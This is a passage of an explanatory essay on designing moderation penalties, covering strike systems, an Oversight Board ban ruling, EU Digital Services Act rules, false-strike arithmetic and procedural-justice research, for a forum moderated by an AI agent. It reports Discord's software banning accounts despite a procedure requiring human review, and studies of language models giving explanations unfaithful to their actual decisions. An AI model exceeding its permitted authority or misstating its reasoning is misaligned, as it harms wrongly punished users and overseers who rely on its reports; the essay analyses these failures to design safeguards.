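The man with the bakery may post his link again next week, so Pereira can't wait for a trial before deciding how violations add up and what penalties they lead to. Meta has had to make the same choices for far more people, and a ruling on one of its bans shows how badly a penalty system can work even when the final decision is right.

### Ten restrictions and a ban

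The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was the Board's first ruling on a permanent ban, not just on individual posts. Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. A third called her a whore and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Meta also gave the Board two posts that didn't involve her. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other called for the deportation of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport.

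Meta had already restricted the account ten times for other violations, and seven of those restrictions lasted 30 days. Every restriction stopped the account holder from broadcasting live but still let him post pictures, which was how he made the threats.

The journalist got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, Meta removed the sexual accusation and added a strike, but left the bullseyes up. Meta found them in a second review and closed the account because of the danger to her, although the account was close to but still below the number of strikes that triggers a ban.

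The Board agreed with the ban because it considered the threats credible and thought that nothing milder would keep the journalist safe. It also held the man's record against him, saying the number of strikes showed that he did not respond to "warnings or escalating sanctions". The threats justify the ban on their own, but the argument from his record is weak. The sanctions had escalated only in length, and elsewhere in the ruling the Board doubts that losing live broadcasts does much to stop people from breaking rules in ordinary posts. Nobody knows whether he would have stopped if Meta had prevented him from posting for a week.

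Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out five principles for social media companies instead:

1. Users should have clear and complete rules on what leads to a permanent ban.
2. A banned user should get detailed reasons, including what part automation or a government request played.
3. Companies should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
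4. Appeals should be fair and effective, with room for written reasons and priority for human review in edge cases.
5. Companies should publish detailed figures on the accounts they close.

Under the first principle, a company should publish how many strikes lead to each penalty and have several levels of penalty. Meta committed to neither in its response. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised initial responses to the recommendations after a review.

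### Which violations count

An operator can remove a post without recording a strike, and often should. Meta's *Counting strikes* explains when the company does this. If someone posts their own financial information, Meta takes it down to protect them from fraud but doesn't record a strike. It also doesn't count most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or more severe violations in posts more than four years old. When it removes several posts at once without notifying the user at each removal, it may count them as one strike.

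That last rule should be firmer than "may". Repetition justifies a heavier penalty mainly because the person continued after being told to stop. The bakery owner's father posted his link in four threads before anyone warned him, so he should get one strike. Giving him four would punish him for the slowness of the forum's agent.

For the same reason, a strike should count only if the member received notice of it. The forum should not record a strike when a member posts her own telephone number and the agent hides it to protect her. Strikes for insults should count too, but only a moderator can issue them.

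### Combining severity and repetition

Meta keeps separate totals for standard and severe strikes, and closes an account when either reaches its limit. It can also close an account after a single violation that it considers "egregious", such as posting child sexual exploitation material. Meta used this route, which the Board calls "one and done", against the man who threatened the journalist.

These two routes to a ban make sense, since nobody should have to receive five death threats before a platform acts. But users can't tell which violations belong to which route. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes that the Board found the difference between "severe" and "egregious" unclear. The Board had been asking about part of this for years. When Meta reformed its penalties in 2023, the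 Board repeated its request for more openness about severe strikes.

A points system can punish repeated minor offenses as severely as a single serious one. Suppose an operator gives a misplaced sales listing one point and a threat five, and bans anyone who reaches five. A man who lists his bicycle on the wrong board five times would be banned, just like someone who threatens to shoot a journalist, even though repeating his mistake doesn't make him dangerous. If he can't learn where listings go, the forum can stop him from posting listings.

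EU law requires platforms to consider more than a total. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act says that an online platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see that it is illegal without any real analysis. The platform must decide case by case and consider at least these factors:

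- how many such items the person posted in a given period
- what share of everything they posted this was
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, where the platform can tell

The article applies the same test to people who frequently send manifestly unfounded reports or complaints. The platform must again give a warning first, then stop processing their reports and complaints for a while. It must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples of what it takes into account and how long suspensions last.

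Ordinary strike systems ignore the second factor. Someone with five violations in six posts is probably there to break the rules, whereas someone with five in a thousand may be careless or unlucky, but both have five strikes. Automatic suspension at a fixed number of strikes would therefore be hard to reconcile with Article 23.

Article 23 doesn't cover most moderation, which enforces private rules against legal content. For that, the Act requires more generally that platforms be diligent, objective and proportionate. The Act's preamble also leaves platforms free to take stricter measures over manifestly illegal content connected with serious crimes, so Article 23 doesn't rule out an immediate ban for child abuse material. The Act exempts small companies from the article, and Pereira's is probably one of them. She would still do well to use the four factors, because a sensible moderator would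 want to know them.

### How many steps

Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, but Facebook has a much fuller set of penalties. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, lists them. The first strike brings a warning. At two to six strikes, the user temporarily loses particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike prevents the user from posting or commenting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven and the tenth for 30. Severe violations can bring extra restrictions from the first strike. Further violations lead to a ban, but the page doesn't specify how many.

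Meta does not apply these posting suspensions on Instagram. It told the Board that the only temporary restriction it places on an Instagram account for breaking the rules is to stop it from going live. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can go live. A user with 300 followers could therefore go from a warning to a permanent ban without noticing any penalty in between.

A user who looks up the rules may also find two different answers. The Board found that one of Meta's pages says a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, while *Restricting accounts* puts it at ten. Someone with six strikes who read the second page would think she was still four short of that restriction. The mistake is easy to fix, but it defeats the main purpose of publishing a scale, which is to let people know where they stand.

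Facebook used to suspend people after fewer violations. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied its automated deletions, a second recent violation was enough for a 24-hour suspension. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) explains that the old system moved quickly to long penalties such as 30-day blocks, which frustrated people who had made honest mistakes and taught them little about the rules. Meta also found that long blocks made violation trends harder to spot and sometimes kept bad actors on the site longer, presumably because people who can't post don't commit the violations that would get them banned.

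More steps protect people from errors, but they also let a determined offender do more damage before being banned. Which matters more depends on how often the enforcer is wrong.

### How false strikes add up

Suppose Pereira considers automatically banning anyone who gets five strikes in a year. If the agent wrongly finds a violation in 0.2 percent of posts that break no rule, a member who posts 1,000 times a year and never breaks a rule can expect two false strikes a year.

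She might get none or six. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false strike makes another no more or less likely, the number closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The chance of five or more is

1 − *e*⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4!) = 1 − 7*e*⁻² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3 percent. If all 2,000 active members post this much and behave this well, the forum bans about 105 innocent people in the first year.

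With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, she expects one false strike, and her chance of getting five falls to about 0.4 percent. The forum then wrongly bans about seven people instead of 105. Halving the error rate cuts wrongful bans by a factor of 14 because each ban requires five errors against the same person. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's deployment of more advanced AI systems meant to enforce its rules more accurately. Under a strike system, even a small improvement in accuracy could prevent many wrongful bans.

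The forum's monthly audit might not catch the worse of the two agents, which wrongly strikes 0.2 percent of posts, or 4,000 out of two million a year. If it hides 200 posts a day, 5.5 percent of those decisions are wrong, so an audit of 200 would find 11 errors on average, one more than the mandate allows. The agent would get two innocent members banned every week and still pass nearly half of its audits.

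Errors in practice are rarely independent. A member who writes in dialect, or whose hobby involves pictures that the agent misreads, will collect false strikes much faster than other members. Suppose the average error rate stays at 0.2 percent, but 200 members face a rate of 1.1 percent and the other 1,800 face 0.1 percent. Nearly all of the 200 would reach five strikes within a year. Total wrongful bans would rise from 105 to about 204, and most would fall on this group.

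### How long strikes last

Meta's strikes expire after a year. If strikes expire sooner, unrelated errors are less likely to accumulate. The table shows how many of the 2,000 innocent members would have five active strikes at once during their first year, again assuming independent errors and no successful appeals.

| Strikes expire after | Wrongful bans at 0.2% | Wrongful bans at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
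| One year | 105 | 7 |
| Six months | 33 | 2 |
| Three months | 5 | Fewer than 1 |

The risk also grows the longer a member stays. If strikes expire after one year and the error rate is 0.2 percent, her chance of a wrongful ban within two years is about 18 percent. That is more than three times the first-year figure, because five strikes in any twelve months lead to a ban, even if that period starts in her first year and ends in her second.

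If strikes expire quickly, patient offenders can escape the later sanctions. Someone who posts an advertisement every ten weeks would never have more than two live strikes if each lasted three months. He would have three if they lasted six months, and would reach five if they lasted a year. Six months seems a fair compromise for the forum, provided that the third strike has a useful consequence.

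Having a person check strikes prevents far more wrongful bans than shortening the expiry period. If a moderator reviewed every strike and caught four out of five false ones, the innocent member would expect 0.4 false strikes a year instead of two. Her chance of reaching five in a year would fall to about 0.006 percent, or about one wrongful ban every eight years across the whole forum. This estimate is optimistic, because a moderator who reads the agent's finding first may be inclined to agree with it.

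Pereira's volunteers can't check 200 decisions a day, but they could wait until a member has three live strikes, reread all three posts, and then judge the fourth and fifth as they come. That way, no one would reach five strikes without a person having checked each one. At 0.2 percent, with six-month expiry, about 440 innocent members a year would get a third strike, adding eight or nine cases a week, which six volunteers could manage.

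By the same calculation, about half of the innocent members would have two live strikes at some point in the year, so an automatic one-day mute at the second strike would silence more than a thousand people who had done nothing wrong. The research on Facebook also couldn't establish that a day's suspension adds anything to a warning. A second warning is therefore better than an automatic penalty, and the bakery owner's father should get one if he posts the link again.

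### Matching the penalty to the conduct

The Board's most practical suggestion is a read-only period, during which people can still use their accounts to read but can't post. When someone breaks the rules in ordinary posts, the Board expects this to influence their behaviour more than a ban on live broadcasts would. Nobody has tested the two against each other, but a broadcast ban is unlikely to prevent these violations because it leaves people as free to post as before. The forum already has a read-only penalty, since muted members can still read.

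A narrower penalty is often enough. The man with the bicycle can lose the right to post listings, and a member who keeps promoting her shop can lose the right to post links, but both can still chat with their friends. This also limits the harm if the strikes turn out to be wrong. It works less well for insults, because people can post them anywhere they can type.

A penalty can spread across more services when the operator is larger. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a developer called Noah lost a secondary Google account on 28 November 2026 while trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email because of a Gemini subscription. Google said that its automated systems for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended the account by mistake, and that the suspension had nothing to do with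 his use of AI. It restored the account within a day.

Google also said that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only that service. That is a sensible rule for penalties, but Noah's suspension came from a system meant to protect account owners. A thief who gets into a Google account can read the email and use it to reset passwords elsewhere, so there is a good reason to lock everything at once. To an owner who is wrongly locked out, though, the lock feels exactly like a ban. It should last only until she can prove who she is, and Google said it would let more people do so by text message.

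Another complaint from the same weekend is more troubling. Ed Andersen tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, and his Google Payments account froze. He said this stopped his advertising income from Google, which then got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays creators. He didn't describe losing his whole Google account. But each system apparently reacted to the one before it, and perhaps no one decided that a problem with a shop payment should affect a video channel.

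A sanction should therefore extend to another service only if the danger does, as when a stolen password endangers every service behind it. A misplaced sales listing is a problem only on the sales board. Before connecting two services, an operator should also work out how the combined penalty would harm someone who had done nothing wrong. On the forum, even a muted or banned member needs a way to write to the moderators so that she can appeal.

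### Which violations skip the steps

A violation should lead to a penalty without a warning only if the harm is serious and hard to undo, as with a credible threat or the publication of someone's home address, and waiting for a second violation would be worse than the risk of punishing a mistake. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, asked Meta to say in each of its policies when a violation can lead to a permanent ban. Readers would then see the possible ban next to the rule it concerns.

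A platform can skip the warning without imposing a permanent ban. The Board criticises Meta for having no penalty between closing an account over an egregious violation and relying on the strike system. It suggests a long, fixed-term suspension where there are mitigating factors. Meta already has such a penalty for public figures who incite or praise violence during civil unrest.

An example Meta gave in 2023 shows why there should be steps between a warning and a ban. Someone posts a friend's name and address to tell people about a party. Without context, this looks the same as posting a stranger's address so that people will harass her. Hiding both posts immediately is right, because a delay could allow the harm, but banning both people would punish one of them for announcing a party.

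How much a single violation proves also depends on where it appears. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, announces a second case that Meta referred. In February a human reviewer decided that an Instagram account's profile picture broke the rules. The picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and the account's name contained a racial slur. Meta removed the picture, added a severe strike and closed the account, which had posted nothing else.

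Meta said it would have removed only the photograph if it had appeared in an ordinary post. It considers a profile picture evidence of what an account is for. That inference is reasonable for an account with nothing else on it, and closing such an account destroys no photographs or conversations. The inference would be much weaker for somebody who had posted about gardening for eight years and changed her picture last night. In her case, Meta could remove the picture, suspend her until she replaced it, and see what she did next.

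Spam on the forum poses the same problem with lower stakes. An account that has posted three advertisements and nothing else is there to advertise, but a newcomer who posts one advertisement and also asks a question about headphones may just not have read the rules.

### The heaviest sanction without a person

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had a sensible answer to this question but failed to carry it out. Its system looks for child abuse images by comparing uploads with known illegal material. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes how it banned people for pictures of chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Discord wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and July 2026, and it banned another 200 in a single weekend.

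Discord knew that its comparisons could produce false matches, so the system was meant to pause a user's uploads until an employee had looked at the image. 楊 (2026), in *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封*, reports that the company's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, confirmed that the software banned the account instead, and that the ban stayed in place even when an employee cleared the image. Discord said it had restored every account, but a user-written note on a post about the affair disputed this.

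Discord seems to have avoided calling the system AI, but the label made no difference to anyone it banned. The problem was that software could ban people based on an automated match, whatever the written procedure said. With its ban permission removed, Pereira's agent can't fail in this way.

The other fault kept people banned after they had been cleared, because Discord's bans lasted until software lifted them and that software failed. A 24-hour mute ends by itself, so the member gets her account back even if the volunteers are asleep or never get the message. Anything an AI enforcer does before a person has reviewed it should also expire unless that person extends it. Hidden posts are an exception. A moderator has to check those, because an address that reappeared after a day could do the same harm as before.

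When a system flags a suspected image of child abuse, the seriousness of the harm justifies pausing the person's uploads immediately, but a permanent ban can wait until someone has looked at the picture. The pause already keeps the person from sharing more such images on the service, so banning them a few hours earlier adds very little protection. An instant ban also leaves people whose chessboards set off the system facing a terrible accusation.

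How long a pause may last depends on how much it harms the person. A day's pause is an irritation for a forum user, but a courier paused on a delivery app loses a day's wages. The app's operator should therefore either have a person review the case within an hour or two, or pay her for the lost time if the suspicion proves false.

### The forum's scale of penalties

Pereira can now write the scale. A member gets an ordinary strike for advertising, a misplaced sales listing, an insult or an off-topic post. The strike lasts six months, and all the rule-breaking posts a member makes before receiving a warning count as one strike. The agent uses its 24-hour mute to stop harm that hiding posts can't, never as a penalty for reaching a certain number of strikes. Moderators can always choose a milder penalty. If a check has found that the agent or moderator has a conflict of interest, their replacement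 decides.

The journalist's case shows a gap in the mandate. Members gave the agent no authority over threats, so a threat posted at night would stay up until a volunteer woke. Pereira should ask the members to let the agent hide apparent threats. Until they agree, the agent may only raise the alarm.

| What has happened | What the agent does at once | What a person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| First ordinary strike | Hides the post and sends a warning; for insults and off-topic posts, only alerts a moderator | For insults and off-topic posts, whether to hide the post and record the strike |
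| Second live strike | The same, with a warning that a moderator will review a third | The same |
| Third live strike | Hides the post if its mandate covers the rule; alerts a moderator | Rereads all three posts and cancels any false strikes. If all three stand: no links or listings for 14 days, or a 3-day mute for insults |
| Fourth live strike | The same | After checking the new strike, a 7-day mute |
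| Fifth live strike | The same | After weighing the number, share, seriousness and intent of the violations, a 30-day mute; a ban only if a second moderator agrees |
| Prohibited posts arriving faster than five an hour | Hides them and mutes the member for up to 24 hours | Whether to lift the mute early or extend it to 7 days |
| An account with at least three advertisements and no other posts | Hides them and mutes the account for 24 hours | A ban, without the earlier steps |
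| Someone else's private details | Hides the post; mutes the member for up to 24 hours if the details reappear | No strike for an honest mistake; otherwise a mute of 7 to 90 days, or a ban if the aim was to expose the person to harm |
| A threat of violence | Alerts a moderator; hides the post if members have approved this | A mute of 30 to 90 days where there are mitigating factors; otherwise a ban |

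## Giving notice, reasons and a chance to answer

Under the forum's scale of penalties, the man with the bakery gets a warning for his first strike. He could take it as a fair correction from a forum he likes, or as an insult from a machine that has mistaken him for a spammer. According to an influential theory, how he takes it will affect whether he follows the rules afterwards.

### Tyler's theory

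Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides. They accept a decision against them more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, list the criteria that people seem to apply:

- voice, the chance to give their views or explain their situation
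- neutrality, which means that the authority applies its rules consistently and is open about how it does so
- respect, including ordinary courtesy
- trustworthy motives, meaning that the authority seems sincerely concerned about people's needs

Tyler also claims that people who are treated fairly come to see the authority as legitimate, and then follow its rules because they think they ought to. If so, they are likely to obey even when nobody is watching, which fear of punishment can't achieve. *In a New Light* (Venkatesh, Tyler and colleagues, 2021) argues for applying this to websites, because platforms have copied the criminal law's reliance on punishment even though most of their users mean well.

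The theory also holds that fairness matters so much to people because fair treatment shows them that they belong to a group and have some standing in it. Outsiders can't show them that, so people care more about the outcome when they deal with outsiders. Katsaros and colleagues were therefore unsure whether the theory would hold on platforms, whose users may not feel part of any community. The doubt is greater for an AI agent, which isn't a member of any group. A courteous notice from the forum's agent might still show members that they belong and have standing if they see it as coming from the forum, which voted for the agent's mandate.

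### What rule-breakers on Twitter reported

Katsaros and colleagues surveyed people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. Twitter had locked each of them out until they deleted the tweet. It invited 186,405 of them to take the survey, and 10,487 started it. The researchers then matched each person's answers to their recorded violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it.

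Respondents could give several reasons for posting the tweet. About 33 percent thought it was appropriate, 18.5 percent were defending themselves or someone else, 12.8 percent saw other people post similar things, and about 10 percent lost their temper. Only 1.6 percent said they wanted to hurt someone. A quarter of respondents believed that Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure whether it did, although Twitter had notified all of them of a violation within the past month.

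The 1.6 percent figure is surely too low, because few people admit to malice, a bully can tick "I thought the person I was replying to deserved it" instead, and nearly 95 percent of those invited never started the survey. But even if the true share were ten times higher, most of these people could have learned something from an explanation.

Respondents rated the process poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 2.16 that it was fair and 1.63 that Twitter had considered their point of view. Those who felt more fairly treated were less likely to break the rules again. Overall, 22 percent of respondents did so, and in one of the paper's regressions, each extra point on the procedural justice scale was associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower chance of another violation. Whether people agreed with Twitter's decision had no separate association with whether they broke the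 rules again.

These relationships are weak, since perceived fairness and past violations together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, and past violations were the stronger predictor. How much someone valued feeling safe on Twitter predicted later behaviour about as well as perceived fairness did, and a notice is unlikely to change how much someone values feeling safe.

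Feeling respected had the strongest correlation with later behaviour, and believing that Twitter listened to feedback about its rules correlated almost as strongly. Having had an opportunity to give one's point of view had the weakest correlation. The differences are small, but they suggest that giving people a text box to state their view matters less than giving them a say in the rules.

The survey can't show that fairness changed anyone's behaviour. Someone who distrusts all authority will probably rate Twitter's process as unfair and also keep breaking its rules. Katsaros and colleagues accept that they found only an association, yet they write that procedural justice is "effective in online platform environments". Twitter paid for much of the study, and two of the authors were advising the company at the time.

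### A randomised test on Facebook

Tyler, Katsaros and others had already run two studies on Facebook, which they published in 2021. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from Yale's Social Media Governance Initiative, summarises both. The first was another survey of people whose posts Facebook had removed, and it found the same association between perceived fairness and later behaviour.

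The second was an experiment in which a randomly chosen group received a lesson about Facebook's rules in the week after a removal. They later followed the rules slightly more than people who didn't receive the lesson, and they submitted significantly fewer appeals. Because the lesson was assigned at random, these differences can be attributed to it.

The experiment is better evidence for explaining rules than for Tyler's theory that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate and therefore obey it. SMGI counts the result as support for procedural justice because procedural justice includes openness about rules, but explaining a rule can change people's behavior without making them feel fairly treated. In the guide's example, a parent posts a picture of an unclothed child running through a sprinkler. Once she learns that the platform removes such pictures to protect children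 from predators, she will probably stop posting them, whatever she thinks of the platform.

### The dispute about cause

Criminologists have argued for years about whether fairer treatment by the police makes people see them as more legitimate and therefore obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the research and found no good evidence that it does. Their main objection is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from history, family and neighbourhood, so one polite encounter can't change them much.

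This objection applies less to the forum because a new member has no history with it, though he may already be irritated by years of dealing with other websites. Nagin and Telep are also most sceptical about violence and theft, which people think wrong however the police behave. People don't have the same built-in objection to mentioning a daughter's bakery in four threads, so an explanation matters more there.

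A large trial has since tested the whole chain. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues randomly assigned 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston to two groups of officers. Officers on half the streets had 40 hours of training in procedural justice, and those on the other half had half a day of training in patrol tactics. The researchers also paired the 28 officers by similar background and randomly split each pair between the two groups.

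The training changed how officers behaved. Observers rode along with officers without knowing which ones had been trained, and scored the trained ones 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural justice. Trained officers made over 60 percent fewer arrests. After allowing for earlier differences, recorded crime was 14 percent lower on their streets than on the other streets. Residents of their streets were also less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

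But residents did not see the police as detectably more legitimate, either on their own street or across the city. If fair treatment reduced crime, it apparently did so in some other way. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support Tyler's full model.

The evidence on crime is weaker than the evidence on behaviour. Calls from the public about crime fell by only 9 percent, which could be chance. Recorded crime may have dropped because officers who make fewer arrests also record fewer crimes, but the drop was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. The legitimacy result also has a weakness. Trained officers provided only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets, so residents may have been judging other officers.

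*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports a meta-analysis of 28 studies of police training. People who dealt with trained officers had 1.62 times the odds of complying or cooperating. They also had 1.58 times the odds of seeing the police as legitimate, but that figure came from only seven evaluations and could have been due to chance. This leaves open whether the training increases compliance by making the police seem more legitimate.

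Pereira shouldn't expect better notices to reduce violations by much. She has another reason to write them, which is that treating people fairly is worthwhile whether or not it makes them obey. Nagin and Telep also accept this reason in the case of the police. If the agent removes a man's post, he is owed an explanation, even if he later posts the link again.

### What a notice has to contain

European law requires such an account. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, a statement of reasons must include at least:

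- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts behind it, including, where relevant, whether somebody reported the post
- where applicable, whether software found the post and what part software played in the decision
- the law or the term that the operator relied on, and why the post breaks it
- how the person can challenge the decision, including through the courts

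The statement must arrive by the day the restriction starts and be specific enough for the person to use those remedies. Operators don't owe one to people they have no contact details for, or for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. The bakery owner's father is therefore owed a statement, because his posts were neither deceptive nor numerous, but a company with fifty throwaway accounts is not. Article 23 probably doesn't apply to Pereira's small company, but Article 17 covers every hosting service, so the company must comply with Article 17 if it serves members in the EU.

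The notice the Toronto nurse received would have failed this test, because it didn't explain why a healing wound counts as graphic violence or disclose that software had made the decision.

People disagree about how specific the reasons must be. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that a platform must fit the explanation to the case and identify which aspect of the content it objects to. That seems right, since someone can't defend a forty-minute video without knowing which part is the problem. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) discusses the EU's public database of platforms' statements of reasons under the name "automated transparency". A category from a fixed list helps researchers count decisions, but it rarely gives the person whose post was removed enough information.

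Research on Reddit suggests that explanations have practical benefits as well as legal ones. SMGI describes a study of 32 million posts in which people who received an explanation for a removal had fewer posts removed later. The researchers estimated that explaining every removal could cut the chance of another by 20 percent. Full comments also worked better than short tags. The University of Florida reports similar results from another Reddit study, in which removals affected later posts more when moderators explained them. However, moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for people who seemed willing to learn.

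### Saying that a machine decided

An operator might prefer to hide that software made the decision. In the survey experiments on perceived legitimacy, people rated algorithms below experts. SMGI reports that people often feel disrespected when they think only computers reviewed their case, even on platforms that spend heavily on human reviewers.

The Reddit study is more encouraging. People who got an explanation from a bot had as few posts removed later as people who got one from a person. However, volunteers had removed the original posts, and the bots only delivered the reasons. The study therefore shows that people can learn a rule from an automated message, but not that they accept an automated decision as readily as a human one.

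The forum's agent should disclose its part in a decision. Article 17 requires this where it applies, and a member who finds out that "Emma from the moderation team" is a language model will have good reason to distrust every later notice. The disclosure should also be exact. "We use a combination of technology and human review" is probably true of every platform, and it doesn't tell the member whether anybody has read her post. If nobody has, the operator should say so in the notice, because she will then also know what an appeal could add.

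### Asking first

It is often best to explain a rule before anyone has broken it. Around 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider a reply before sending it if its software judged the reply potentially harmful. More than a third did. After one prompt, people wrote on average 11 percent fewer offensive replies. These are the company's own early figures and concern insults, but the design suits rules against repeated links even better, because software can count links without judging tone.

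When the bakery owner's father pasted his link into a second thread, the forum could have shown him the advertising rule, pointed him to the sales board and had him confirm that he still wanted to post. He would probably have stopped there and had no strike to appeal. A spammer would post anyway, but he could not then claim that nobody had told him the rule.

Once a post is up, the agent should ask before acting if a delay would do little harm and the member may know something that would change its decision. A post on the general board that offers headphones "to a good home" might be a sale or a gift, so the agent can ask which it is. If a post contains a telephone number, the agent should hide the post, as with any private details, and then ask whose number it is.

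Moderators should almost always ask a member for an explanation before imposing a heavier penalty. By a member's third strike, the agent has already hidden the posts, so waiting two days for her answer does the forum very little harm. The moderator must also be able to change the penalty in light of her answer, because otherwise asking only wastes her time.

A chance to answer can turn into a trial. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from a Chinese community that commissions anime-style drawings. When someone suspects an artist of secretly using AI, they can challenge her to draw something new on a livestream while members watch and then vote, often with money at stake. Drawing live lets the artist show her skill, but it can't prove how she made the earlier picture, and interviewees described people treating a refusal as an admission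 of guilt. The accuser won every finished contest they reported, though most of the interviewees were accusers or intermediaries.

The forum should never count silence against a member, because she may be asleep, on holiday, or unwilling to discuss her daughter's business with a machine.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

If a language model writes the notice, the stated reason may not be the actual reason for the decision. A model produces an explanation like any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. If the verdict comes first, the model writes something that would justify it. Nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the computation that led to the verdict.

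Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Then they changed one or two details. Five other models tried to predict the new answer, with and without having seen the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

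(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the score is about 33 percent. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model that outsiders lack.

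But for the leading models, about 6 to 9 percent of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Nobody has measured this rate for forum moderation. If it were the same there, an agent that hides 200 posts a day would send 12 to 18 misleading notices. A larger model wouldn't necessarily do better, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

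*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It says these explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit them. It also points out that asking for an explanation can change the decision. This may be useful to an operator, provided the agent has to explain itself every time, not just when somebody complains.

Evidence from moderation itself is harder to interpret. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the policy of the social network Bluesky, divided into 177 rules, and asked for decisions with short justifications and supporting excerpts. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cited similar rules when they agreed about a post, but their citations diverged when they disagreed. When one called a post rude and the other called it safe, the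 first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it.

The citations alone don't show whether each model followed the rule it cited or reached a verdict first and then found a rule to match. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to the instructions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, so the text of the rules does influence decisions. But *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) found that models often recognise the relevant evidence in a post but fail to combine it with the rules to reach a decision that the rules support, and a fluent notice can hide this failure.

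### Tying the reason to the rule

Pereira can't make the model's account of itself reliable, but she can make the notice depend on it less. For each post, the forum's software could work like this:

1. The agent copies out the rule and the exact passage that may break it, before it gives a verdict.
2. Ordinary software checks that the mandate covers the rule and that the passage appears word for word in the post.
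3. The software removes the passage and shows the agent what is left. If the agent still finds a violation of the same rule, something other than the passage is influencing it.
4. A fresh copy of the agent sees only the rule, the passage and any facts the rule depends on, such as how many threads contain the link. It should reach the same verdict.
5. The software builds the notice from the published rule, the passage and those facts. The agent may add one sentence to connect them.

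If any check fails, the agent leaves the post up and a moderator decides. When a post reveals private details, the agent should hide it first, then run the checks. The extra runs take little compute at 200 posts a day.

Together, steps 3 and 4 test whether the passage was necessary for the verdict and whether it was enough. They give the member a reason she can check by reading one rule and one sentence of her own post, though not a full account of what happened inside the model.

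Enforcement can be biased even when each decision has a good reason. The gaming community's bot could hide complaints about the sponsor's headset, accurately citing a rule against repeated posts, while leaving up equally repetitive praise. Swapping the product names and rerunning the agent, as in the test for favouritism towards a developer, could expose the bias.

### Two notices for one post

Suppose the agent has hidden the father's post in a thread about weekend cooking. Many websites would send something like this:

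> We removed your content because it goes against our community guidelines. We want everyone to feel safe here. Further violations may cost you your account. Thank you for your understanding!

It is perfectly polite. He has posted nine times this week and can't tell which post it means, and the mention of safety may leave him wondering what is dangerous about bread. He also can't argue, since he doesn't know what the forum accuses him of. A better notice would look like this:

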